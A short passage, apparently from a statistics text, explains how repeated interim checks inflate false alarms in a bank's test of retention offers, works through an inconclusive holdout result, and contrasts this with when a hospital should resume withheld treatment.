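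Checking too often causes false alarms. If a policy has no effect and the bank applies the usual 5% test ten times as data accumulate, it will see at least one significant result about 19% of the time. The bank can either check less often or require a larger difference each time. With ten equally spaced checks, requiring a difference of about 2.6 standard errors instead of 2 keeps the overall false alarm rate at 5%.

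Often the result will be poor but not conclusive. Suppose that after a year the bank has lost 60% of its 500 holdout customers and 58% of the 4,500 who received an offer. The estimated gain is −0.6 per offer, with a range from about −1.5 to 0.3. The bank could enlarge the holdout to half of the selected customers the next year. If offers still reduced the loss rate by 2 percentage points, that year's data alone would put the whole range just below zero. The bank would also avoid making 2,000 offers that would probably lose money.

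Waiting for a conclusive result is reasonable when a mistake only wastes a discount. But a hospital that has stopped treating a group of patients should resume treatment as soon as their survival falls clearly below what the model predicted, and investigate the cause afterwards.
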